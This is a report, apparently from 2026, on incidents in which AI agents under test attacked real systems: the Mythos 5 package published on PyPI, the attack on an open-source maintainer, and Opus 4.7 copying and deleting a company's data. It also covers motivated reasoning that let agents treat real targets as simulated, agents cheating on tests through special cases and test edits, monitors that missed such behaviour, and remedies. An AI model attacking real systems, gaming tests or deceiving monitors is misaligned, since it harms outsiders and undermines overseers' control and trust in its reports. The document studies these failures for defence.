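### Unusual conditions and a narrow margin

AISI says it observed a few events under very specific conditions and can't tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The test differed from ordinary use in several ways, though some of the differences are smaller than they look.

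The misuse filters were off, and AISI says that nobody can buy the models in the configuration it tested. But iTnews reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work without the filters built into Fable 5, a related model that is generally available. Internet access is also normal for a coding agent, which may need it to download dependencies and open pull requests.

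In a number of runs, a faulty task prompt led the agent to think that no solution existed within the rules. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and AISI's report both treat this as part of the background to the attack. AISI thinks a nearly impossible task pushes a model towards breaking rules, but in some runs agents took unsanctioned actions even though they had the instructions they needed. An employer can also give an agent an impossible task without realising it.

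Nobody had told the agents what they must not do online, as Out-Law also notes. AISI had assumed that a model trained to behave well would not need to be told. The incident is less alarming because such an instruction is easy to add, provided that agents would obey it.

The most important difference is probably the task. AISI had asked the agent to break into a network, so it was already looking for things to attack. An agent asked to speed up an invoice search has much less reason to attack a stranger's project, so the incident is weak evidence about how often coding agents would do this in everyday work.

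AISI nevertheless says that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because the outcome depended on people's vigilance and not on a technical barrier. The caveats don't undermine this conclusion, since they mostly concern how likely an agent is to make such an attempt. A maintainer who receives the pull request faces the same risk whether or not somebody misconfigured the agent's instructions. Requiring approval from a second established contributor would have been a technical barrier, but many small projects have only one maintainer.

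### Whether the agent knew its targets were real

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In August, AISI could not say how far the agent believed they were. If it did believe this, the attack might have been an honest mistake about where the test ended.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary to save space. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the pull request and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the agent was on the real internet.

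Starting from each version of the summary, they let Mythos 5 continue the task for up to 50 turns, with a simulator generating the websites' responses so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, for each version, they asked the model whether the attack was within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

After about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But in all 25 trials that included all 16 statements, it continued the attack or its preparations for it when it resumed the task. Adding a section to the summary that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 trials. A ban in the user's original instructions might work better.

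Given these results, an honest mistake is not a convincing explanation, at least on its own. The model could give the right answer when asked and then not act on it. It also had poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers about this, it pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the repository, but many human developers keep such files. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the project was part of the exercise.

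Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, but they don't know enough about Anthropic's training to confirm this.

A monitor that checks transcripts for sabotage may let an action pass if it accepts the agent's claim that the target is simulated. Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident for this reason. A monitor should therefore also judge the agent's actions, such as opening an account on a public website, whatever reason the agent gives.

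Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether the behaviour was limited to one run. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved outsider in 60% of its attempts. The figure was 32% for GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, and 8% or less for the other six. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its attempts it wrote that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

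Anthropic's newer models did much better, with rates of 1% or less. Constantin reports that Anthropic likewise found that its newer models began the original attack far less often in replays. But in AISI's simulations, the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of attempts. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

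Anthropic published its analysis on 23 October, the same day as AISI's, and called the episode "a serious failure of alignment". The two analyses agree, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between separate investigations would be, because the teams shared and discussed their findings. Each also has a stake in the explanation, since AISI ran the test and Anthropic built the model. AISI is giving the transcripts to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for a third review, but METR does not appear to have published any findings yet.

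## The package an AI model published, and the search for similar cases

On 18 July 2026, a week before the attack on the open-source project in AISI's test, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI during a hacking test for Anthropic. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test connected to the internet. The package was available for less than an hour, and 15 real systems installed it.

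Anthropic found out six days later by searching its stored transcripts. That search identified three incidents but missed a fourth, and Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for others.

### Less than an hour on PyPI

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the test, which a company called Irregular built. Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It found a document with instructions for the fictional company's new developers to install a Python package that did not exist. It decided to publish malicious code under the package's name and wait for the company's machines to install it.

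Getting a PyPI account took most of the run. At one point Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a phone number. Anthropic thinks a human participant who had to go to such lengths would probably have realized that this was no longer an exercise.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic says it believes all 15 systems belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolation to check them. One firm's scanner leaked its login details during the installation, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the firm's live database. The delay to harm, measured to the theft of those details, was therefore under an hour.

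Detection took even less time. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14* of a journalist's newsletter, checked PyPI's public records and found that PyPI had quarantined the package within 18 minutes. The records also list 19 downloads that day by pip, Python's standard installer. That number could be consistent with Anthropic's count of 15 systems, because one system may download a package more than once.

Anthropic says PyPI's own security systems removed the package, while Heute's *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026) credits a security expert in Vienna who spotted the malware and warned others. Both accounts could be true if the expert's warning set off an automatic block. Either way, a one-day waiting period would have protected ordinary users. But the quarantine did not lead anyone to Anthropic, which learned what its model had done only from its own records.

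### Three incidents, then a fourth

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. It searched 141,006 runs in which a model could have had internet access, and by the next day it had found three incidents. Anthropic initially reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

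To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent for the search. In August, while gathering transcripts to give to METR, the company noticed that the search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. These runs contained a fourth incident, from January.

| Model | What it did | When | When Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's details | January 2026 | August 2026 |
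| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company in four runs, copying user data and deleting records | April 2026 at the earliest | 24 July 2026 |
| Internal research model | Broke into one outside system | April 2026 at the earliest | 24 July 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published the package and entered a security firm's database | 18 July 2026 | 24 July 2026 |

The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) partly explains why. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

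Random sampling catches common problems but often misses rare ones. The four incidents involved seven runs. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 5% of its runs (a hypothetical figure), the sample would have had only about a 30% chance of including at least one of the seven.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

After the fourth incident, Anthropic cast a much wider net. It included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with many tests unrelated to cybersecurity and transcripts from training. It also included the logs of subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of a job. Anthropic searched all this in two stages:

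1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet). It passed on 9.2 million transcripts.
2. Claude then reviewed those 9.2 million for harmful behaviour.

The share that went to the second stage was 9.2 ÷ 481, or about 1.9%, roughly one transcript in 52.

The first stage is meant to reduce the number of transcripts that need careful reading. A program can find a web address without understanding the transcript around it, but judging what an agent did takes a capable reader. Even after the first stage, a person spending one minute on each transcript would have needed more than 70 years of full-time work. A minute would also have been too short for a transcript like the one published from the Mythos 5 incident, which is 1,022 pages long.

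Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because the second stage will filter them out. Misses are a bigger problem because nobody looks again at the other 472 million transcripts, so even a good second-stage reader can't catch them.

Anthropic's search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring about attacks of this kind, but finding four known cases is a weak test of how many the search would miss. A search that missed a third of such cases would still find all four about one time in five. Anthropic also designed its search after seeing the four incidents.

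A better test would be to hide transcripts of known bad behaviour among the real ones and count how many the search finds. Anthropic already has suitable material, because it has recreated these incidents in simulations.

False alarms are hard to avoid at this scale. Seven harmful runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had to read 920 false alarms alongside the seven real cases. Anthropic does not say how many false alarms people actually had to read.

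The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* suggests that few other developers could afford a search like this. It also points out that companies are legally required to report an incident only once they know about it. A company that never searches may therefore have nothing to report, so these rules would work better if they also required companies to search.

### What such a search needs

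The first need is complete records. Anthropic could find the January incident in August because it still had the transcript. If it had deleted transcripts after 30 days, like the invoicing company in the first section, this one would have been gone about six months before anyone looked. Keeping records is not enough, though, because Anthropic's search in July didn't cover some of the transcripts it had kept. Someone also needs a list of every place where agents run and where the records from each place are stored, including tests built by outside companies.

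The searchers also have to describe what they are looking for. Internet access was a good sign to start from, because none of the four incidents could have happened without it. Sabotage of source code seldom has such a clear sign. The agent that dropped the permission check from the invoice search could have done so without the internet, and many honest agents use the internet to download dependencies. A search for that kind of change might start with edits to tests, login code or build scripts that the task did not call for. It would probably match far more innocent work, so there would be much more to read in the second stage.

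Finally, as with the AISI incident, the reader cannot simply accept the agent's claim that its targets are simulated. Mythos 5 made this claim repeatedly. Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results that the model had received during the run, one at a time and without the surrounding transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised that it was dealing with real systems in only about 1% of its actions.

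The copies were the same model and had the same evidence, so the difference came from the context. This suggests having the reader judge the commands and results before reading the agent's reasoning. The reasoning is still worth reading, because early in the run Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay".

### Safeguards that would have caught it

One monitor that Anthropic uses to review stored transcripts would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic found that three other safeguards would have caught it:

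- **A new blocking monitor.** Anthropic built this after the July disclosures. When a model tries to escape from a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says it catches these incidents reliably, which is the least one would expect of a tool built in response to them.
- **The misuse filters on Claude Fable 5.** These would have blocked the Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents, but the tests ran without them, as AISI's did.
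- **Claude Code's auto mode.** This checks an agent's proposed actions before they run, and it would have refused 66% of those that Mythos 5 took. After three refusals in a row it asks the user what to do, so a person would probably have noticed.

All three look for hacking or dangerous actions. None is meant to spot a missing permission check in an otherwise ordinary edit, so their success here doesn't show that they would catch sabotage in code.

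The easiest safeguard would have been to cut the test off from the internet, as Anthropic and Irregular had meant to do. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that tests are offline before each evaluation. They should also check that the task can be solved, as AISI now does.

Anthropic now also advises that prompts say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence is a claim about the test, and an agent that finds it false still has no instruction to stop.

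An instruction at the start of a long run may not be enough to keep a model within its task's limits. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with a reminder to stay within those limits, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier. The original run had almost 1,900 actions.

### From operational failure to biased reasoning

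In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs an agent and connects it to its tools. On this reading, the models attacked real systems because the test gave them wrong information, and the newest of the three stopped when it identified its target as real.

By 31 August Anthropic had added two problems with the models themselves, which its September assessment described in detail. One was biased reasoning, meaning the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. The other was recklessness, meaning they continued with the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. The agent's explanation had misled human readers too.

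The experiment with isolated results was one reason for the change. Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after the model decided to publish the package, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did, even though the evidence that the internet was real had kept growing.

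In a more telling test, Anthropic replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the internet was or might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet it went ahead in about 45% of them, much the same as before. An explicit statement that it had reached the live public internet did stop the original plan, but in 22% of those replays the model searched for a simulated place to publish the package.

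As in AISI's study of the attack on the open-source project, an honest mistake about the test is therefore not a convincing explanation.

The other two models that Anthropic studied closely behaved differently. Opus 4.7 usually recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, the model always admitted that no one had. Clear notices that access was forbidden greatly reduced or ended its attacks, so its main failing was not checking whether it had permission.

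The internal research model was the one that had stopped by itself, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Its good behaviour in the original run may have been luck. It takes repeated runs to find out how often an agent would do what it did in a single transcript.

The revised reading is limited because Anthropic used AI models to classify most of the answers, and Mythos 5's answers varied with the wording of the questions. Tools that examine the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that its stated beliefs differed from its internal state. It therefore remains unclear whether Mythos 5 "knew" that the internet was real. The operational failure was also real, and the new findings add to that account without replacing it.

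Anthropic did not find a single root cause, but it found a training decision it regrets. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on some impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. Staff found the other version much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. It now thinks this choice probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually badly behaved.

Anthropic expects such behaviour to be rare in ordinary use, where nobody is asking for a cyberattack, but its own simulations give some reason for doubt. It gave models software and data-engineering tasks that they could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of their test environment. Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 never did. This suggests that an impossible task can cause the problem without any instruction to hack. However, Anthropic designed these tasks to be impossible,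 and nobody knows how often employers set such tasks by accident.

### What if an agent hides its actions?

Anthropic found that the models never tried to hide evidence of what they had done, which made the search much easier. The transcripts recorded the web addresses, the attacks and the reasons the models gave for them, so the main difficulty was finding seven runs among hundreds of millions.

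The lack of concealment in these four incidents is reassuring, but a search that finds openly recorded attacks may miss sabotage that an agent is trying to hide. Finding no further cases is therefore only weak evidence that no hidden ones exist. Defenders also cannot assume that a model like Mythos 5 would always be open, since it used fake identities in the AISI incident, although AISI could still read about them in the transcript.

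Investigators looking for concealed sabotage therefore need records that the agent does not write, such as network logs, the project's history and the package registry's own data. In the PyPI incident, for example, Anthropic had not named the package, but someone using the name Boyd identified it as "mlflow-ui" with the help of AI. Hakan then checked the identification against PyPI's download counts and change log. The public malware database OSV now lists the package and attributes it to Anthropic's agent.

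Outsiders could also check by searching the transcripts themselves. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. METR could therefore find cases that Anthropic missed and test Anthropic's explanation of the known ones.

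METR does not appear to have published the results by early December. It has published two other reviews of Anthropic since the agreement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on that risk report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research. For that assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. If Anthropic does the same with the incident investigation, outsiders will have to take much of METR's judgement on trust.

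## Tests and review in pull requests written by agents

An unexplained edit to a test is one of the few signs of sabotage that could be searched for in ordinary code changes, but it is useful only if it stands out from the edits agents normally make to tests. Coding agents change tests in roughly half of their pull requests, and a comparison of 114,134 pull requests in October 2026 did not settle whether agents weaken tests more often than human developers do. There is better evidence that much of the agents' code reaches users without being run by any test, and that AI models sometimes cheat on tests to finish a task.

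### How much of the changed code the tests run

A test can reveal a fault in a line only if it runs that line. Line coverage is the share of a program's executable lines that at least one test runs. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, measured line coverage for the lines that agents changed. They collected 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents, 532 in Java and 4,350 in Python. Of the 4,387 that changed the program itself, 49.6% also changed its tests.

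The coverage figures come from a smaller group of 213 Java and 1,664 Python pull requests that developers had merged and whose projects the researchers could build and test. The researchers ran each project's tests on the new code. If the agent had also changed tests, they undid those changes and ran the tests again to measure how much of the new code the project's existing tests covered.

| Measure | Java | Python |
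|---|---|---|
| Changed lines that existing tests ran | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| Average gain from the agent's own test changes | 15.6 points | 9.6 points |
| Requests with test changes in which coverage rose | 35.9% | 22.5% |
| Changed error-handling lines that no test ran | 86.0% | 81.0% |

In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, existing tests ran none of the changed lines, so passing them gives almost no evidence about the change. The error-handling figure is based on only 43 lines for Java, but 1,356 for Python. Error handling matters for slow-acting harm because it may not run until something goes wrong, long after the merge.

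New tests in a pull request can also falsely reassure reviewers. In about three-quarters of the Python requests where the agent's test changes didn't cause more of the changed lines to be tested, the agent had added tests that ran other code. In many of the corresponding Java requests, existing tests already ran every changed line, so no improvement was possible. In the remaining Java requests, agents deleted 82 tests and added 31. A defender would want to look at those deletions first, but the counts don't show why agents made them, and some of the deleted tests may have checked features that the same change removed.

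### Do agents weaken tests more than people do?

*Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compares 6,582 pull requests made with agents and 3,122 made by people. Similar shares included tests (42.9% of those made with agents and 40.0% of those made by people). The researchers classified by hand a sample of the requests that included tests. Alongside changes to the program, agents more often added new tests (68.4% against 54.8%), while people more often modified existing ones (43.5% against 20.6%) or deleted them (4.8% against 0.9%).

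That comparison mixed projects with very different testing habits. The October follow-up, *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026), compared agents and people within the same 391 Java projects. Across all projects, the two groups changed tests about equally often. In a typical project, however, 55.0% of agents' pull requests changed tests, compared with 45.8% of people's pull requests of the same size. The overall figures hid this difference because agents did more of their work in projects that test less.

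The follow-up confirmed the other differences. Per 100 pull requests, agents added tests in about 7 to 10 more than people did, modified existing tests in 5 to 8 fewer, and deleted tests in 1 to 4 fewer. In the 95 projects whose tests the researchers could run, they compared pull requests that changed tests and found no clear difference between agents and people in how much of the changed program code was covered. The low coverage in the July study may therefore be due to the projects as much as the agents.

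Agents change existing tests less often than people do, but a single edit can weaken a test, so the kind of edit matters more than the number. A test normally runs some code and checks the result with one or more assertions. Without any assertions, it can fail only if the code crashes. Agents removed every assertion from 0.79% of the existing tests they modified, compared with 0.49% for people.

Agents did this more often than people overall, but a few projects account for much of the gap. The statistical model estimated that agents did it far less often than people in a typical project and more often in about 22% of projects. Some of the tests may also have kept their checks in a separate helper function, which the count ignored. Milanese and colleagues conclude that their data do not show whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do.

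Subtler weakening of tests is harder to count. Agents and people each removed or rewrote at least one assertion in roughly 14% of the tests they modified. A rewritten assertion may be stricter or looser than the old one, and counting assertions does not show which.

### Who would notice

In the follow-up, agents' pull requests took a median of 0.6 hours to merge, against 9.7 hours for people's. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found that half of the 2025 pull requests from OpenAI's Codex in popular projects closed within about two minutes of opening. A fast merge gives the project's other members little chance to read the code, though developers may have read it before opening the request.

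Later edits to a test suggest that somebody returned to it. For Devin, another coding agent, 59% of the requests that touched tests only in the initial version received further edits to those tests before closing, compared with 4% for Codex. Haque and colleagues could not tell whether a person or an agent made the later edits. More tests now need this attention, because the share of agents' requests that touched tests rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July.

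Approval records can be misleading too. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology startup whose agents worked through human accounts. The software coordinating them merged seven pull requests in 58 seconds, before the first automatic check on the new versions had started. The records looked the same as those from a working two-person control. GitHub offers remedies, such as separate accounts for automation and a rule that someone else must approve the latest edit, but a team has to turn them on. One company's experience doesn't show how common the problem is.

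*Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) examined 4,022 pull requests from agents. Automatic checks and human reviewers together missed 81.1% of the genuine leaked credentials, such as passwords or access keys written into the code, before merging. Leaked credentials should be relatively easy to catch, because they are visible in the diff and a reviewer can recognise them without understanding the whole program. People had introduced 67.6% of them, and a check limited to the agent's own edits would have missed those.

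Sakib and colleagues suggest that developers may be less vigilant when they work with agents. To establish that, researchers would need to compare this miss rate with the rate for similar work done without agents. Most of these leaks were presumably accidents, but missing a password is still a bad sign for reviewers' ability to catch flaws that take more thought to recognise, like those in the experiments on human reviewers described earlier.

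### Cheating to pass a test

Studies of merged code rarely show what an agent was trying to do. Researchers can learn more about intent by setting a task that an honest agent cannot pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, if the instructions specify that a function should return 4, the altered test might require 5. The agents were told to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant that the agent had cheated.

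OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks drawn from real software projects when one expected result in the tests had been changed to a wrong one, and on 2.9% of short programming puzzles altered in the same way. Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including writing code that checks for a test's input and returns the expected answer.

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran the puzzles on newer Claude models in November 2026:

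| Model | Cheated | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 180 | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 180 | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 120 | 1.7% |

Half of these tasks contained two tests that contradicted each other, and no model passed any of those tasks. On the other half, Sonnet cheated 43% of the time. All the cheats were special cases in the program, and none left an edited test behind, so a reviewer who compared only the old and new test files would have missed them.

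The two studies used different instructions and tools, so their figures don't show whether models have improved. Puzzles may understate the problem in larger projects. *SpecBench* (2026) gave agents 30 larger programming tasks and compared their scores on tests they could see and on hidden tests. The gap grew with the complexity of the task.

Simple measures reduced the cheating substantially. On 60 puzzles, Sonnet cheated 22 times when given no warning, 8 times when told that an AI reviewer would read the session, and once when told not to write special cases for the tests. Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for human help, which cut GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory tests in real projects from 54% to 9%. This option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating but made agents worse at tasks they could solve honestly. Making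 the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and prevented agents from editing them, though agents could still write special cases.

Asking the agent what it did takes even less effort. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the models disclosed the special case in all 55 cheats he examined. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats. A project could put the question in its pull request form, although an agent that meant to deceive might not answer truthfully.

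AI monitors that read transcripts can also catch cheating. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, the monitors detected 86% to 89% of cheats on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the tasks from real projects, which are closer to what a company would need to monitor.

Some of this behaviour probably comes from training. Models practise on tasks that software scores automatically, and a faulty task can reward them for cheating. In April 2026 Anthropic paused changes to these training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use. Only some of the flagged environments gave models opportunities to cheat, while others had broken tasks or wrong settings. Anthropic repaired them before using them again. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its monitors, which kept faulty environments in training for longer.

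Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible, to study the effects. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's released models did not go as far in the same simulations. Such environments were far more concentrated in this experiment than in normal training, but the result gives a team some reason to check an agent's other work after catching it cheating on a test.

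### Why cheating and sabotage can look the same

Suppose an agent's pull request deletes the invoicing program's test that one customer can't open another customer's invoice. A reviewer can't tell why from the deleted lines alone. The agent may have broken the permission check by accident and removed the failing test to finish the job. It may have removed the test so that a later flaw would go unnoticed. Or the company may have replaced the feature, leaving the test with nothing to check.

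The transcript may help tell the cases apart, because an agent that cheats to finish a task has often just seen a test fail. But this sign isn't reliable. In Ghosh's experiments, 39 of the 55 cheats came after at least one failed test run. In the other 16, the agent read the tests and wrote the special case before running any of them.

As with the kernel patches, defenders can repair the damage without knowing the motive. Whoever notices that the invoice test is missing can restore it and see whether the new code passes. An alarm about a weakened test can therefore be useful even if the agent wasn't attempting sabotage. Most alarms will probably be of this kind, because agents are likely to cheat to finish a task much more often than they commit sabotage.

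One safeguard is to run the old tests on the new code before accepting any changes to the tests. If the agent has removed both a permission check and its test, the old test will fail. A person then decides whether the requirement has really changed. This takes only one extra test run per pull request and follows the same idea as the read-only setting in ImpossibleBench.

A project can also require a person to approve every deleted test. Judging by the October figures, this would affect at most about one in twelve of the agents' pull requests that change tests in a typical Java project. Requiring approval for every modified test would create much more work, since modifications are far more common.

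### Mutation testing

The old tests won't fail if the agent weakens a test now and the harmful change comes months later. Mutation testing can reveal the weakness before then. A program makes small deliberate errors in the code, one at a time, and runs the tests on each altered version, called a mutant. If all the tests pass on a mutant, it has survived, and a real error of the same kind could get through too.

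Take a website that accepts anyone whose age is at least 18. It has three tests, for ages 17, 18 and 30. An agent deletes the test for 18. The tests for 17 and 30 still run every line of the rule, so line coverage stays at 100%. Now the mutation tool changes "at least 18" to "over 18":

| Age tested | Expected result | Result under "over 18" | Is the test still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Refuse | Refuse | Yes |
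| 18 | Accept | Refuse | No |
| 30 | Accept | Accept | Yes |

The two remaining tests pass, although the website would now turn away every 18-year-old. The original three tests would have caught the error.

The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests catch. Suppose the tool also tries "at least 17", "under 18" and "accept everyone". The original tests catch all four mutants, so the score is 100%. Without the test for 18, the remaining tests catch three, and the score falls to 75%.

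The main drawback of mutation testing is the computing time, because each mutant needs its own test run. If a test suite takes two minutes, for example, one machine would need almost a week to test 5,000 mutants but only an hour to test 30. A project can spread the work over several machines, or run only the tests that execute the altered line.

Mutating only the lines that a pull request changes would produce fewer mutants, but it would miss the example above, where the agent changed a test and left the program alone. For a request like that, the tool should mutate the code that the old test ran. It can then run the old and new tests on the same mutants and report any that only the old tests caught, which shows the reviewer what protection the project has lost.

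People have to review the surviving mutants, and some are harmless. If the website records age in whole years, "over 17" means the same as "at least 18", so no test could tell them apart. Comparing the results of the old and new tests avoids most of this review, because a mutant that behaves exactly like the original survives both sets of tests.

Mutation testing only alters code that exists, so it can't detect that a permission check has been removed. It works best alongside running the old tests on the new code.

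Mutation testing could also help show whether agents' edits made tests better or worse at catching errors, a question the October study left open. Line coverage and assertion counts can't show this, but trying the same mutants against the tests from before and after the edits would. Milanese and colleagues had already run both versions of the tests for 3,619 merged pull requests.

### Groups of agents

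Companies increasingly divide a job among several agents, which creates another way for a problem to go unnoticed. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model, and none had instructions to cause harm.

In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and stay within a cost limit. Doing both was impossible on the data provided, so the agents had to choose between patient safety and the cost limit.

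With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by single agents. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and only about one point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models ranked differently on a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A model's behaviour alone, or in a team on one kind of task, was therefore a poor predictor of how a team would do on another.

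On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program as a whole, to discover that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem once they found it. These three differences accounted for 84% of the gap between the two. Each programmer had a part to build, and problems in the combined program could easily fall outside everyone's part. The explanation held less well for the recommender.

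Having agents review each other's parts did not reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with one agent who was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any file. It brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of single agents, though one model's teams still fell eight points short on the recommender.

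These agents were checking a program they had built together, so the results don't measure how well agents review a pull request. But they suggest that approving each part separately is not enough. For a large change made by several agents, a company could make one reviewer responsible for testing the combined result and let that reviewer delay the merge.

Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test and explicitly forbade cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when working alone, and in 94% when it saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

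In one experiment, rejecting cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a rejected cheat still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate reduced the rate to 20% when the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, but 82% still cheated after the same warning when the record marked it as accepted. A team that finds a cheat should therefore reject the change and also remove the cheat from the material that other agents read.

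## An automatic check for backdoors in commits and releases

A program with a backdoor usually passes its tests because it still does what it should. It also does something extra for anyone who knows the trigger, which no test checks for. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli) presents Lily, a tool that looks for this extra behaviour whenever the code changes. In trials on 13 open-source projects, Lily detected backdoored commits 90% of the time and raised false alarms on harmless ones 0.2% of the time. But backdoors are so rare that almost all its alarms in everyday use would be false.

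### What Lily compares

A program can do calculations by itself, but it has to ask the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. Each of these requests is a system call. A backdoor needs system calls to affect anything outside the program.

*ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example based on sudo, a Unix tool that runs a command with another user's privileges. If someone enters a wrong password, sudo prints an error message. Suppose a backdoor makes it accept one secret password from anybody. Entering that password makes sudo run the command instead, which uses different system calls from printing an error.

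Lily records which types of system call the program makes for each input, but not how often or in what order. It checks a new version in five steps:

1. It runs the new version on inputs saved from fuzzing earlier versions, and records the combination of system calls that each one causes. These combinations count as normal.
2. It fuzzes the new version for ten minutes and keeps the generated inputs that reach new parts of the program.
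3. It compares the system calls from each of these inputs with the normal combinations. If one matches exactly, Lily treats the input as harmless.
4. If none matches, Lily gives the same input to the old version. If the old version makes the same combination of calls, the change did not cause the behaviour, and Lily again treats the input as harmless.
5. If the behaviour is both unusual for the new version and absent from the old one, Lily raises an alarm. It then traces which of the changed lines the input ran and which lines led to the unusual calls.

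Lily builds its baseline of normal behaviour from the new version so that legitimate changes don't trigger it. For example, if a developer makes the program log every request, the extra system calls appear in the first step and become part of the baseline.

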